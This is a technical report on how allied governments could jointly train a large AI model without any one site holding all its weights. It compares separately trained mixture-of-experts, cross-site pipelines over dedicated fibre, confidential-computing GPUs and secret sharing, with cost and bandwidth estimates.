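Each owner's new expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, so the new experts also tend to work with one another. When Shi and colleagues let owners train without the frozen expert, the combined model averaged 38.8 on a set of benchmarks, barely above the public model's 36.9. With the frozen expert, a model with three added experts reached 46.7, or 47.8 after a little extra router training on public data. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

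The method needs no links between sites during training. Its largest version has 37 billion parameters, far more than FoMoE's test model. The method's results are the best evidence that parties can train experts separately and still get a useful joint model. Each party also keeps its own data, whereas Pluralis's compressed pipeline lets every site read the training text. Shi and colleagues tried to extract training documents from a combined model and recovered 0.7 percent of those they tested, compared with 0.1 percent from a model that had never seen them.

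The main weakness for joint custody is how much the owners share at the start. The public model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, while each owner added about 4.3 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Each owner therefore had 31 percent of the final parameters, including the part trained on by far the most text. An alliance could start from a weaker public model and do more of the training in the separate experts, but those experts would have more time to diverge. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that experts can diverge from the public one, and from each other, even with FlexOlmo's method. It adds a second training stage to adjust the router.

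Other researchers have extended the approach. *MetaMoE* (2026) trains the router on carefully chosen public examples instead of private data, and *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies separate training to the later stages of a model's development. Both assemble the experts into one model at the end, so whoever does this has all the weights.

### How much stays hidden from each site

If a fraction f of the parameters is in experts and M sites divide them without overlap, each site lacks

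f · (1 − 1/M)

of the model. Suppose 90 percent of the parameters are in experts and four sites hold a quarter of the experts each. Every site has the 10 percent that all of them share and 22.5 percent in its own experts, for a total of 32.5 percent. The other 67.5 percent stays hidden. Zhang and colleagues' 7.3-billion-parameter model has almost exactly these proportions, so each node would have held about a third of it if the frozen copies had not been there.

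The result depends heavily on the design of the model:

| Model, divided among four sites | Parameters in experts | Held by each site | Hidden from each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoMoE's 54-million-parameter test model | 4% | 97% | 3% |
| FoMoE's 104-billion-parameter design | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Worked example | 90% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 26.5% | 73.5% |

Splitting a model into four equal groups of layers would hide 75 percent of its weights from each site. Splitting by experts hides almost as much if nearly all the weights are in experts. Sharing experts between sites quickly reduces the hidden part. If each expert in the worked example were at two sites, every site would have 55 percent of the model. Two of the original four sites could also reach 55 percent by pooling their parts.

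All these divisions meet condition (a), that no site stores all the weights at one time. Condition (b), that no site sees them all over the course of the run, depends on keeping each expert at one site. FoMoE has an optional mode that reassigns experts at random every few rounds. With four sites, a host that saved every expert it received would have about 94 percent of all the experts after ten assignments, although the older copies would be out of date. An alliance would lose little by turning this mode off. In the four-site test, perplexity was 124.5 with random assignment in every round and 121.4 with fixed assignment. Random assignment might help more if sites had very different data, but Sani and colleagues did not test this.

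FoMoE's coordinator would break condition (c), that no operator or store holds every part, because it distributes the weights and collects the updates. This is easy to avoid if each expert always stays at a single site. Each site could randomly initialize its own experts and train them without sending them anywhere. The coordinator would then need only the shared layers.

Testing the joint model would then be harder, since no site could run it alone. The sites could send tokens to one another's experts for occasional tests. This would be slow, but testing requires far less text than training does, and it requires no backward pass. Without such tests, the members could train for months before discovering that their experts did not work well together.

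Condition (d), that no site can cheaply rebuild the rest, is harder to meet than the percentages suggest. A site in FoMoE has every attention layer, the embeddings and some experts in each layer, and trains this combination as a working model at every step, whereas a site in a pipeline has only a group of layers that can't process text without the others. Developers may also want experts that work in small groups. *EMO* (2026) describes a model trained so that users can run subsets of its experts independently, with no loss of performance in the full model.

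The same property helps when a member government leaves. The remaining sites lose only the departing member's experts and can continue training with their own, whereas a pipeline would have to stop. The departing member also has a model that it can keep training alone.

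## Ordinary pipeline and tensor parallelism over dedicated fibre

Compressed activations and separately trained experts are ways to cope with slow links. Governments could instead build fast links and keep the training software that developers already use inside data centres. This would avoid the main uncertainty about the newer methods, which is whether they harm a frontier-sized model. Large companies have connected distant data centres with private fibre, and a state-backed project could do the same.

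The companies' links show that fibre can support a large training run over 1,000 kilometres. However, the best-documented company runs split only the data between sites and kept a full copy of the model at each one. The evidence for splitting the model itself comes from simulations and small tests.

### What companies divide between their data centres

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. The sites divided only the training data, and each kept a full copy of the model. Each site combined the gradients from its own GPUs, then exchanged totals with the other. The software sent the gradients in chunks while other work continued, which hid most of the delay. The run reached over 96 percent of the speed of the same number of GPUs in one data centre.

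Microsoft has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) says that Microsoft partitions the model across these sites with pipeline or tensor parallelism. If so, it would be a precedent for a split model at the largest scale. But the only source it cites for this, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), describes the network between the sites and does not mention dividing the model. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that "each GPU sees a slice of the training data", shares its results with all the others, and updates the model at the same time as they do, which is data parallelism. That description is simplified for general readers and does not rule out a pipeline as well, but neither Microsoft account supports the claim in *PowerScale*.

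Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes Google sites that are further apart, with three around Omaha about 15 miles (24 kilometres) from one another and a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometres) away. The network company DriveNets has joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart into what its marketing director, Shai Haim, presents as a single GPU cluster. His description is consistent with splitting either the model or the data between the two sites.

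The companies each control all their own sites and have no reason to hide the weights from any of them, so their preference for full copies does not show that a split model would fail.

### How an uncompressed pipeline runs between sites

Engineers can split an ordinary large run between two countries at a boundary between pipeline stages. Each site uses tensor and data parallelism internally and holds all the copies of its own stages, so the sites never exchange weights. No site holds the complete model, and the activations don't have to be confined to a small subspace.

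An uncompressed pipeline also makes it easier to keep training data confidential, because only the first and last sites need the text. With Pluralis's compression, every site must know which tokens it is processing. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could therefore keep the first and last layers on its own premises and rent cloud machines for the layers in between. The activations might still reveal something about the text.

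#### The pipeline bubble

Engineers call a pipeline's idle time at the start and end of each batch the bubble. Most pipelines use a schedule called 1F1B (one forward, one backward), in which each stage, after a short warm-up, alternates between the forward pass of a new microbatch and the backward pass of an older one. Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026), in *GeoTrain*, give the time for one training step as

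T = Σ τ(q) + (M − 1) · max τ(q).

Here τ(q) is the time that stage q needs for both passes of one microbatch, and M is the number of microbatches. The sum over all stages is the time the first microbatch takes to get through the pipeline. The other M − 1 microbatches follow at the pace of the slowest stage. If all Q stages are equally fast, the share of time that each one is idle is

(Q − 1) / (M + Q − 1).

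With four stages and 64 microbatches, the pipeline leaves chips idle only 4.5 percent of the time. Developers can't increase the number of microbatches without limit, because they must either enlarge the batch, which eventually stops improving the model, or make the microbatches too small to use the chips efficiently.

#### Hiding the delay between sites

Distance adds a second kind of idle time. Suppose two sites each hold one stage that takes 50 milliseconds for a forward pass and 100 for a backward pass, and a transfer between them takes 75 milliseconds. A microbatch then takes 450 milliseconds from the start of its forward pass at the first site to the end of its backward pass there, with 150 spent on computation at each site and 150 in transit.

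The standard schedule allows the first site two unfinished microbatches at a time. The site therefore completes two every 450 milliseconds. Each takes only 150 milliseconds of its time, so it is idle for a third of the run. If it starts a third microbatch before the first one returns, it completes three every 450 milliseconds and never waits.

Dai and colleagues express this as a rule. If a site starts ΔN extra microbatches during the warm-up, it can hide a one-way delay of

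ΔN · (T_F + T_B) / 2,

where T_F and T_B are the times for the forward and backward passes. In the example, one extra microbatch hides exactly 75 milliseconds, which is the time light takes to travel through 15,000 kilometres of fibre. The price is memory, since a site must store the activations of every unfinished microbatch until its gradients return.

Adding microbatches cannot compensate for a link that is too slow. If a microbatch takes longer to send than a stage takes to process it, transfers queue up and the link limits the speed of the run.

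### Simulations and tests of split models

*CrossPipe*, a paper from ETH Zurich, measured both effects on a supercomputer by artificially delaying the messages between two halves of a pipeline. The model's layers were the same size as those of Llama 3 70B. The table shows the time per microbatch in milliseconds. "Reordered" means a schedule that the paper's software adapted to the link.

| Emulated link | Standard schedule | Reordered, same memory | Reordered, twice the memory and batch size |
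|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no delay | 151 | 119 | 108 |
| Long distance (76 ms one way) | 242 | 148 | 115 |
| Low bandwidth (76 ms to send a microbatch) | 241 | 177 | 144 |
| Both | 321 | 196 | 145 |

With the standard schedule, distance and low bandwidth were equally harmful. With a better schedule and more memory, distance added only 6 percent to the time per microbatch, while low bandwidth still added 33 percent. The results were somewhat worse with four sites than with two, with distance adding 20 percent and the two together adding 55 percent.

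The same researchers simulated Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs at two sites. Latencies between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage needed about 109 milliseconds for a forward pass alone. Bandwidth mattered much more. At 64 gigabytes (512 gigabits) per second, the run was 1.3 times slower than in a single data centre. At 4 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was up to three times as fast as data parallelism that exchanged data at every step. That comparison does not apply to DiLoCo, which exchanges data far less often.

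These results strongly suggest that a well-scheduled pipeline can tolerate intercontinental distances, but the link has to be dedicated. *CrossPipe* reports that ordinary connections between cloud regions carry 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second, at most a hundredth of the bandwidth used in the simulated run. Pluralis's compression closes a gap of roughly that size.

#### The GeoPipe testbed

In a hardware test, Dai and colleagues split two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and about 70 billion parameters, across 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data-centre regions. The links between regions ran over 120 kilometres and carried 3.2 terabits per second in total. Each model had eight stages, each on a node of eight chips, and only pipeline traffic left a region.

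Starting extra microbatches early cut the idle share by up to 79 percent compared with the standard schedule. Each training step became only about 9 percent shorter, so idle time must have been little more than a tenth of the original step.

The test also dealt with data loss, which simulations leave out. The fast transfer method used inside data centres slows down badly when the network drops data, and this is more likely on long links. Dai and colleagues used equipment with large buffers that tells senders to pause before the buffers overflow. When they halved the speed of one port, throughput remained steady and the chips did not have to resend anything.

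The main limitation of the test is its short distance. GeoPipe shows that the software and network equipment work together, but light crosses its 120 kilometres of fibre in only 0.6 milliseconds, so the test doesn't show that they would work between continents. Pluralis's uncompressed run across three continents used much slower links, so it is a poor guide to dedicated fibre.

#### When a planner chooses a single site

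Hoang and colleagues developed GeoTrain, a program that decides which GPUs to use, how many layers to give each one and in what order to connect them. It searches for the fastest plan, the one that uses the least energy, or a compromise between the two. Because it can leave GPUs out, its choices indicate when splitting a model is worthwhile for speed alone.

In a simulation with three sites, Hoang and colleagues fixed the bandwidth between sites at 10 gigabits per second and varied the delay. GeoTrain divided the model between two sites for delays of up to 50 milliseconds, but put it all at one site when the delay was 100 milliseconds. It also used a single site when bandwidth was low, even with a delay of only 10 milliseconds. At half a gigabit per second, the lowest speed they tried, one microbatch's activations would have taken about a second to send, more than half as long as a training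 step over better links.

The team also trained small models on up to six real GPUs in two clouds, over connections of 100 megabits to 2 gigabits per second. With two GPUs available, GeoTrain used only one. A step took 27.8 seconds, compared with 43.5 when another planner split the model across both.

The low-bandwidth result agrees with the *CrossPipe* experiments, but the long-delay result probably reflects how GeoTrain estimates time. It adds transfer time to computation time, as if a stage did nothing while its data was in transit. A pipeline that keeps extra microbatches in progress avoids most of that wait. The simulated model was also small, with 12 layers in most tests, so it had little computation to overlap with a delay.

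GeoTrain's choices still matter for an alliance, because any planner that optimises only for speed may put the whole model at one site. The organisers would have to forbid that and accept a slower run to keep the weights divided.

### Why tensor parallelism stays inside one site

Tensor parallelism would also prevent any site from holding the complete weights, since each would hold only a slice of every matrix. But it would be difficult because the sites would have to combine their results so often.

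The feed-forward part of a transformer layer computes

Y = f(X · A) · B,

where X contains the activations, A and B are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function applied to each number separately. In the standard method, each site takes some of the columns of A and the matching rows of B.

Suppose there are two sites, a token's activations are (1, 2), and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Site 1 holds the column (1, 1) of A and the row (2, 1) of B. It computes 1 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 3 and multiplies its row by 3 to get (6, 3). Site 2 holds the column (−1, 1) and the row (4, 5). It computes 1 · (−1) + 2 · 1 = 1 and gets (4, 5). The output is the sum, (10, 8), which neither site has until they exchange their results in an all-reduce.

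Dividing A by columns avoids an exchange between the sites. If they divided it by rows, each site would have only a partial sum for each entry of X · A, and they would have to add those sums together before applying f.

The sites split the attention part of the layer in a similar way, dividing up its heads, which are separate calculations that relate tokens to one another. Each site takes some of the heads and the matching rows of the output projection, and the sites add up their results. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, and two more in the backward pass because the gradient for each part's input is also a sum of contributions from all the sites.

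None of these exchanges can start before the previous one has finished, because each calculation needs the complete result of the one before it. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so for a model with L layers and sites D kilometres apart, every microbatch spends at least

4 · L · D · 5 microseconds

in transit. For a hundred-layer model, that is 2.2 seconds over the distance between Microsoft's two sites, whatever the bandwidth.

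NVIDIA measured a 21-millisecond round trip between Chicago and Ashburn, about twice the minimum for 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Real links are slower than the minimum because cables rarely follow a straight line and every connection along the way adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, as Epoch AI's Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

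Based on the computation times in the *CrossPipe* simulation, two sites that shared every layer of Llama 3 405B would each compute for about 20 milliseconds per layer and microbatch, counting the forward and backward passes. Four crossings of 1,100 kilometres take 22 milliseconds, so the chips would be idle about half the time. At 5,000 kilometres, this would rise to more than 80 percent.

Sites using tensor parallelism could in principle work on other microbatches while they waited, as in a pipeline. But they would exchange activations four times in each of the model's 126 layers, whereas a pipeline sends them across a boundary once in each direction, so the traffic would be about 500 times as large. Based on the 512 gigabits per second in the simulated pipeline, 8,192 GPUs would need around 250 terabits per second. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a total capacity of 200 terabits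 per second, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA recommends keeping tensor parallelism inside a data centre.

### The cost of fibre and the choice of routes

Dai and colleagues consider dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical because they are expensive and often underused. Mehboob and Zink call pipelines over ordinary long-distance networks inefficient and brittle. They add that dividing a model usually means moving huge amounts of training data to the sites.

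The last point matters little for text. A trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the activations that would cross a single boundary in a model as wide as INTELLECT-1.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that cost is not a serious obstacle either, at least on land. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre in its 10-gigawatt plan would carry 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Laying the cable would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres, even with the chips excluded.

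Most of the expense is digging, at about $53,000 per kilometre. The plan's 120 fibre pairs cost only $6,700 per kilometre in total, so a cable with much less capacity would cost almost as much. A single pair carries 51 terabits per second, a hundred times what the simulated pipeline used. At these prices, a 1,000-kilometre link would cost a little over $50 million to lay. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, 100,000 GPUs would cost about $4.2 billion, so the link would add just over 1 percent to that.

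These prices are for underground cable in the United States and exclude undersea sections. Permits may be a bigger problem than money. Epoch AI expects permitting to be complicated even between American states, and a cable between countries would need approval from every government along the route. Microsoft built its network inside one country, partly from fibre it had bought years earlier.

A pipeline could avoid much of this difficulty by using existing cables. Epoch AI's plan needs 30 times the capacity of MAREA because its sites exchange gradients for a model with 72 trillion parameters every five seconds. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a pipeline run like the simulated one but with 100,000 GPUs would need about 6 terabits per second at each boundary, or 3 percent of MAREA's capacity. An alliance could lease that much on cables with spare capacity, and would need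 a new cable only where existing ones lacked room.

Mehboob and Zink's concern about brittleness applies to dedicated fibre too. If an anchor or an excavator cuts the only cable between two stages, the whole run stops until someone repairs the cable. The organisers would need a second route for every boundary, which could double the cost of the links and might be hard to find between some pairs of countries. The backup route could be much longer than the main one, since a pipeline can hide the extra delay, but it would need nearly the same bandwidth to keep the run at full speed.

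## Full copies the host cannot read: sealed hardware and secret sharing

In a layer split, one broken link or absent member stops the whole run. Members could avoid that dependence if every site held a full copy of the model that its host could not read. Sealed hardware would keep the weights inside processors that the host owns but cannot look into. It is fast enough to train large models, but the host has physical access to the machines. Secret sharing would instead give each site random-looking numbers that mean nothing until all the sites combine theirs. It doesn't need special chips, but it makes training thousands of times slower, and the sites would still depend on one another at every step.

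### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. On a GPU server, the processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's software never has, and detects any attempt to alter that memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

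The hardware also provides attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone in another country can compare the report with the program they approved and withhold the decryption keys if the two differ.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that the server's encryption covers main memory, the connection between the main processor and the GPUs and, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation onwards, the links between GPUs. It does not cover a GPU's own memory, which holds the weights in readable form. That memory is in the same package as the chip, where the design assumes nobody can tap it. On eight-GPU servers of the older Hopper generation, NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, so an alliance that distrusted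 its hosts would want newer chips.

### How a sealed run would work

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a simple version for hospitals that want to train a joint model. They send their data over encrypted channels to one protected machine, which returns only the trained model and an attestation of how it was made. An alliance could extend this to a full copy at every site:

1. The members inspect the training program and agree on an exact version.
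2. Each site starts the program, and its processors and GPUs produce signed reports.
3. A key service checks the reports and sends keys only to machines that run the approved version.
4. Each site trains its own copy and exchanges occasional updates with the others, as in DiLoCo. The program encrypts these updates, which need as much protection as the weights.
5. The program encrypts every checkpoint before it leaves protected memory.

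The members would have to control the key service jointly. If one agency could release the keys by itself, it could decrypt any checkpoint, which would violate condition (c), that no operator or store holds every part. The members would also have to read the training program carefully before approving it, because attestation only proves which program is running. If they all approved a program that wrote the weights to an ordinary disk, it would still pass attestation.

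In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called shared control through such hardware hypothetical. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small precedent, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an enclave to test a model on a secret biology dataset. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and it hid the weights from the institute and the data from Anthropic. The test took less than two hours, while a training run would have to stay sealed for months.

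### Measured overheads

Two teams measured training on real hardware in 2026, each on single servers with eight GPUs. The first three rows below come from Asad and Grunseid, with the losses calculated from their step times. The other four come from Verma and Drean.

| Model and training | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 12% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 19% |
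| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, small adapter only | 8 B300 | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B, small adapter only | 8 H200 | 32% |

The GPUs do arithmetic at full speed. The losses come from moving data across protected links and from sending commands to the GPUs, each of which takes three to four times as long on Blackwell. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed, loses more because each step involves less arithmetic but nearly as many commands.

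In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much larger losses, with an average slowdown of 8.7 times on four GPUs and 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA had not yet released software for this kind of training, so the researchers wrote their own encryption for the links between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to hide the transfers. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced its slowdown to 3 times. The 2026 measurements are a better guide because they used NVIDIA's own system and larger models.

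None of these tests shows how much sealing would slow training at a site with thousands of GPUs. Normally, a GPU in one server can send data straight to the network. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must take an encrypted path through the main processors at both ends. They report that this path carries about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) per second per GPU. Ordinary data-centre links carry at least 400 gigabits per second. Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the main processors to become the major bottleneck once training spans several servers.

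Newer hardware may reduce the problem. *NVIDIA's Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that puts 72 GPUs in one protected domain. An upcoming standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs exchange protected data directly.

Traffic between countries would slow down much less. INTELLECT-1's update was about 10 gigabytes, so the encrypted path would add a second or two to a round that lasted over 38 minutes.

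### A host with months of physical access

Chip makers sell confidential computing mainly to cloud customers, who worry about a cloud company's software and staff. A government that hosted a site would be a much stronger opponent, because it would control the building, employ its own engineers and have months to work on the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes published attacks that defeat the current protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA when the attacker has physical access to the server.

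AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both put physical attacks out of scope, and AMD says it plans no mitigation. That may be reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect, but an alliance needs protection from the host that controls the building and its guards.

Members could post inspectors at one another's sites, but the inspectors would have to watch the machines continuously. Every site holds the complete model, so a host that got past the hardware's protection even once could take all the weights. A government that left the alliance would also keep its machines, possibly with the keys still in memory.

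The members would also have to trust the chip makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Whoever controls a manufacturer's signing keys could also produce false attestations. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, which is awkward for a plan like Forethought's, which is partly meant to stop the United States from seizing the model.

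### Secret sharing

Secret sharing, the basis of secure multi-party computation, splits each weight w into random parts that add up to w. The parts are whole numbers, and their sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and three sites share a weight of 0.250, stored as 250 thousandths, and an update of 0.130 that they want to add to it.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Sum, wrapped at 1,000 |
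|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 731 | 904 | 615 | 250 |
| Update | 412 | 87 | 631 | 130 |
| New weight | 143 | 991 | 246 | 380 |

Each site adds its own two numbers and wraps the result, so site A gets 731 + 412 = 1,143, which becomes 143. The sites never communicate, yet their new shares add up to 380, the correct answer.

Site A can learn nothing about the weight from its own share, 731. Even if A and B pooled their shares, they would know only that the weight is 635 plus C's share, wrapped at 1,000. Since C's share could be any number from 0 to 999, the weight could also be any number in that range. The sites can recover the weight only by combining all three shares.

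#### Why multiplication needs communication

Multiplying by a number that everyone knows is just as easy, since each site can multiply its own share. But a model also has to multiply secret weights by secret activations. With two sites, as *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains, the product of x and y is

x · y = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁.

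Site 0 can compute x₀y₀ and site 1 can compute x₁y₁, but neither has both numbers needed for x₀y₁ or x₁y₀. With three sites, six of the nine terms have this problem.

In the standard solution, a dealer picks random numbers a and b, computes their product c, and gives each site shares of all three. The sites then reveal x − a and y − b to one another. These differences look random because a and b are random. The product follows from

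x · y = c + (x − a) · b + (y − b) · a + (x − a)(y − b).

For example, if x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, then c = 6 and both differences are 4. The formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. Each site can compute its share of the result alone, because it only has to multiply its shares of a and b by the differences, which every site now knows.

Every multiplication therefore takes one round of messages. Sites can combine many multiplications in one round if none depends on another's result, but the steps of a transformer must run in order. Comparisons, such as finding the largest of several numbers, take several rounds each.

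### The cost of training on secret shares

Most research on secret-shared transformers, including the GPU systems that *FuseFSS* (2026) reviews, is about running models. The best recent evidence on training comes from *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It trained an adapter with only about 131,000 weights for RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, on shares held by two servers. The table shows the resources used by one training step on 32 short sentences, or about 540 tokens.

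| Connection | Time for one step | Data sent by each server |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigabits per second, 0.8 ms round trip | 60 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| 200 megabits per second, 40 ms round trip | 664 seconds | 26 gigabytes |

Each server had one A100 GPU, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, an A100 would finish an ordinary training step for the whole model on the same text in about 0.04 seconds. Secret sharing was therefore over a thousand times slower on the fast connection and over ten thousand times slower on the slow one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described encrypted methods as about 100 times slower, but that figure came from much simpler networks.

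Faster links would help only up to a point, because one step took more than 1,200 rounds of messages, which would add at least 30 seconds if the servers were 5,000 kilometres apart. The traffic is also far heavier than in a layer split. Excluding the final update of the adapter, each server sent about 42 megabytes per token. Splitting INTELLECT-1, a model nearly 30 times larger, by layers would have sent about 16 kilobytes per token across each boundary, counting both directions.

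Even these figures are too low for joint custody, because only the adapter was secret. RoBERTa's original weights are public, so the servers could multiply by them without exchanging messages. Training all the weights as secret shares took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of traffic on a fast connection, for a task with 32 training examples. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) measured that result on different hardware, and Xie and colleagues cite it.

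Longer texts also make training steps more likely to fail. Shares are whole numbers, so the servers must round after each multiplication, and their fast rounding method occasionally produces a huge error. Xie and colleagues' system detects the damaged steps and skips them. It skipped about a tenth of the steps when inputs averaged 17 tokens, and half when they averaged 100. With the thousands of tokens in a typical pre-training sequence, nearly every step would fail. Exact rounding would prevent these errors but require still more communication.

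Some earlier systems saved time by revealing some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues attacked such systems and, from the intermediate results for one batch of 32 examples, built a copy of the secret adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2 percent of test inputs. The attack was easier because the rest of the model was public, but it shows why the whole calculation has to stay in shares.

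Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is no easier. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put its computing overhead at over 1,000 times. They proposed splitting models by layers because neither homomorphic encryption nor secret sharing was practical for large networks. Secret sharing has improved since then, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model.

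### What the members would have to trust

| Approach | What keeps the weights from a site | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed full copies | The chip makers, and hardware that withstands its own host | The host gets the whole model |
| Secret sharing | At least one site that refuses to pool its shares, and an honest dealer | The colluding parties get the whole model |
| Layer split | Organisers who keep each site to its own layers, and missing layers that are expensive to rebuild | The host gets more layers or retrains the missing ones |

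Secret sharing offers the strongest guarantee, since no amount of computing power can extract a weight from an incomplete set of shares. But a dealer who knows a and learns x − a from any one site can work out x. VeilTune also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, but a government might not.

A layer split needs neither special chips nor a dealer. Each government can see which layers it has sent and received, and it knows that a site has never had the others. But it cannot know how easily that site could replace the missing layers.

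An alliance could also combine a layer split with sealed hardware. A government that defeated the protection at its own site would get only its own layers, and governments that wanted to pool their parts would each have to break into their own machines first. The sealed hardware would add little overhead to passing activations between stages. Asad and Grunseid found that the losses came mainly from exchanges in which many GPUs combine their results, and these exchanges would stay inside each site.

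## Bandwidth and latency compared for one model at four sites

Published runs used different models, chips and links, so their bandwidth figures are hard to compare. Applied to a single model of about 100 billion weights, the same schemes need from 0.2 gigabits to 33 terabits per second. Two of the schemes that need the least bandwidth, a compressed pipeline and separately trained experts, also ensure that no site holds the full weights.

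### The example

Four sites train a dense model (one without experts) with 80 layers and a width of 10,240. Hoang and colleagues count 12d² weights in a layer of width d, so the model has 12 × 10,240² × 80, or about 101 billion, weights. Each step processes 4.19 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 4,096) and takes 10 seconds. A round trip between any two sites takes 100 milliseconds, the minimum for sites 10,000 kilometres apart. Values have 16 bits unless stated otherwise.

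At six operations per weight per token, the run performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, it needs about 640 H100s, or 160 per site.

The formulas use these symbols:

- P is the number of weights (101 billion), L the number of layers (80) and d the width (10,240).
- N is the number of sites (4).
- b is the number of bits per value.
- t is the length of a step (10 seconds).
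- R is the number of tokens per second (about 419,000).

### Full copies at every site

In an all-reduce among N sites, each site sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data, or 1.5 times for four sites. With ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange 16-bit gradients after every step, so each site sends

2(N − 1)/N · P · b / t = 1.5 × 101 billion × 16 / 10 ≈ 240 Gbit/s.

This is an average over the whole step. The link would have to be faster in practice, probably because sites have gradients to send only during the backward pass. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with eight sites and five-second steps, for which the formula gives 28 Gbit/s. At that speed, the simulated chips computed 75 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent required 40 Gbit/s. By the same ratio, the four sites in the example would need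 about 345 Gbit/s.

With DiLoCo, the sites exchange updates once every H steps. For H = 100 and 4-bit values, each site sends

2(N − 1)/N · P · b / (H · t) = 1.5 × 101 billion × 4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.6 Gbit/s.

Simple rounding works only down to about 4 bits. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that, on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09 percent and 2-bit updates raised it by 32 percent.

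#### Keeping the link busy

A link of 0.6 Gbit/s is enough only if it carries data continuously. If the sites stopped training for each exchange, the transfer would take 1,000 seconds, as long as the round, and the chips would be idle half the time. Shortening the pause to 50 seconds would require a 12 Gbit/s link.

Streaming DiLoCo avoids the pause by sending the model in fragments while training continues. Its developers recommend waiting no more than five steps for an update, because longer delays harm the model. If the example's model were split into 20 equal fragments and each had five steps to arrive, the sites could send them one after another without exceeding 0.6 Gbit/s. Five steps are too short to hide much of the transfer if the whole model is sent at once. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of a five-step overlap without fragments, in which compute utilization rose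 only from 53 to 54 percent at 200 Mbit/s and stayed at 36 percent at 100 Mbit/s.

Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, allow an update a whole round to arrive. When they simply applied each update one round late, the loss of a 500-million-parameter model rose from 2.67 to 3.01. They therefore let each site combine its own newest pseudo-gradient with the previous ones from the other sites:

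Δ̃ᵢ(t) = (1/N) · [Δᵢ(t) + Σ Δⱼ(t−1)], summed over the other sites j,

where t counts rounds. A 1-billion-parameter model that used this method reached a loss of 2.46 after 250 billion tokens, compared with 2.45 for ordinary data parallelism. In the example, each update would have 1,000 seconds to arrive.

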